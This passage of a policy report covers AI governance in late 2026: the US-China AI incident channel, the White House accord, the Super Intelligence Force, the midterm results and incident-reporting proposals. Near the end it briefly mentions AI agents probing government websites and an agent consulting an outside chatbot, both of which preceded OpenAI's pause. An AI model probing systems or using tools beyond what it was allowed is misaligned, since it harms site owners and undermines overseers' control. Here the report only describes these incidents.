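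Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a general slowdown for a different reason. He suggested that one wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company could do the same when it found a problem. That works if the company notices the danger and is willing to lose customers while fixing it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge shows how hard this becomes when competitors are close behind.

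### The channel, the accord and the task force

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the countries set up the channel as fast as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, it would open in early December. It could help in the situation that divided RAND's players, who couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI was attacking them, but only if officials believed what they heard through it.

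On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies also had an interest in a voluntary accord, which costs them less than a law and may weaken the case for one.

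Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most of their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This makes official warnings harder to interpret, because "Super Intelligence" may now refer to a system far beyond human ability or to ordinary software such as an email filter.

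On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is therefore due about 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. They are also expected to review how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, according to STL.News, which would fill a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so the report may put more weight on speed than on preparation.

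### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) put the count at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still undecided.

The law firm describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's safety. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide how people voted, except in some local contests, but he thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

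Laws will still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, five more than the Democrats had in WilmerHale's count. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, starting in early 2027. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release.

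Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that Trump's existing orders on AI stay in force, including the June order on voluntary early access to models. But Congress decides how much money the agencies get to carry them out, and it could also pay for the staff that the Pentagon's AI committee lacks.

Local votes may affect the lead time more directly. Voters passed more than 30 measures restricting data centres, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If companies get computing power later, human-level AI may also arrive later, though most voters probably didn't intend that. But the effect could be small. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that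 some only changed zoning or approval rules. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

### What was working by late November

| Step | What people could already use | What was still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | A British testing institute and two editions of a scientific report | Continued access to companies' models |
| Pentagon AGI committee | Nothing public | A report by 31 January 2027 |
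| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | METR's findings after 11 weeks inside | Similar access to employees' for six METR staff |
| US–China channel | An agreement to create it | A tested way to exchange warnings |
| White House accord | Signatures from six companies | Internal controls, auditors and board committees |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four named leaders | A report by about 1 February 2027 |
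| New Congress | Letters asking companies for incident reports | Hearings and subpoenas from January 2027 |

Most of the capacity now in operation is for testing models or gathering evidence. Much less of it would help a government stop a dangerous system or support people who lose their jobs. The older steps also look better partly because they have had more time. Britain's institute needed 13 months to publish its first results, so it would be unfair to call the Super Intelligence Force a failure after two months.

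But the delay still uses up lead time. If the new Congress introduced an incident-reporting bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as New York did, the law would take effect around November 2028. The federal government may also be losing some of its existing capacity. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff changes have affected the federal centre that tests AI models, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. It expects similar questions about cuts at the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

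### What the order of events can't show

Some of the responses in 2026 were planned or under way before the events that seem to have prompted them, so the year doesn't fit a simple chain in which the break-in led to the pauses, the pauses to Amodei's essay, and the essay to the accord and the task force. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force as a sequel to the accord, but according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, he had said a month earlier that he would create an AI task force, well before anyone signed. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November after 11 weeks there, so it must have started by 20 August, more than three weeks before Amodei called for outside evaluators.

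Even when an institution acts soon after an incident, it may be responding to something else. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the agent that consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Both could be right, and OpenAI may have had other, unpublished reasons, such as concern about lawsuits or regulation.

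The dates are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the Pentagon committee, because Rounds introduced his bill almost a year before the attack. Showing that a forecast or an incident did cause a decision would require records of what the decision-makers discussed at the time and which alternatives they considered. Starting in January, Congress will be able to demand some of those records.
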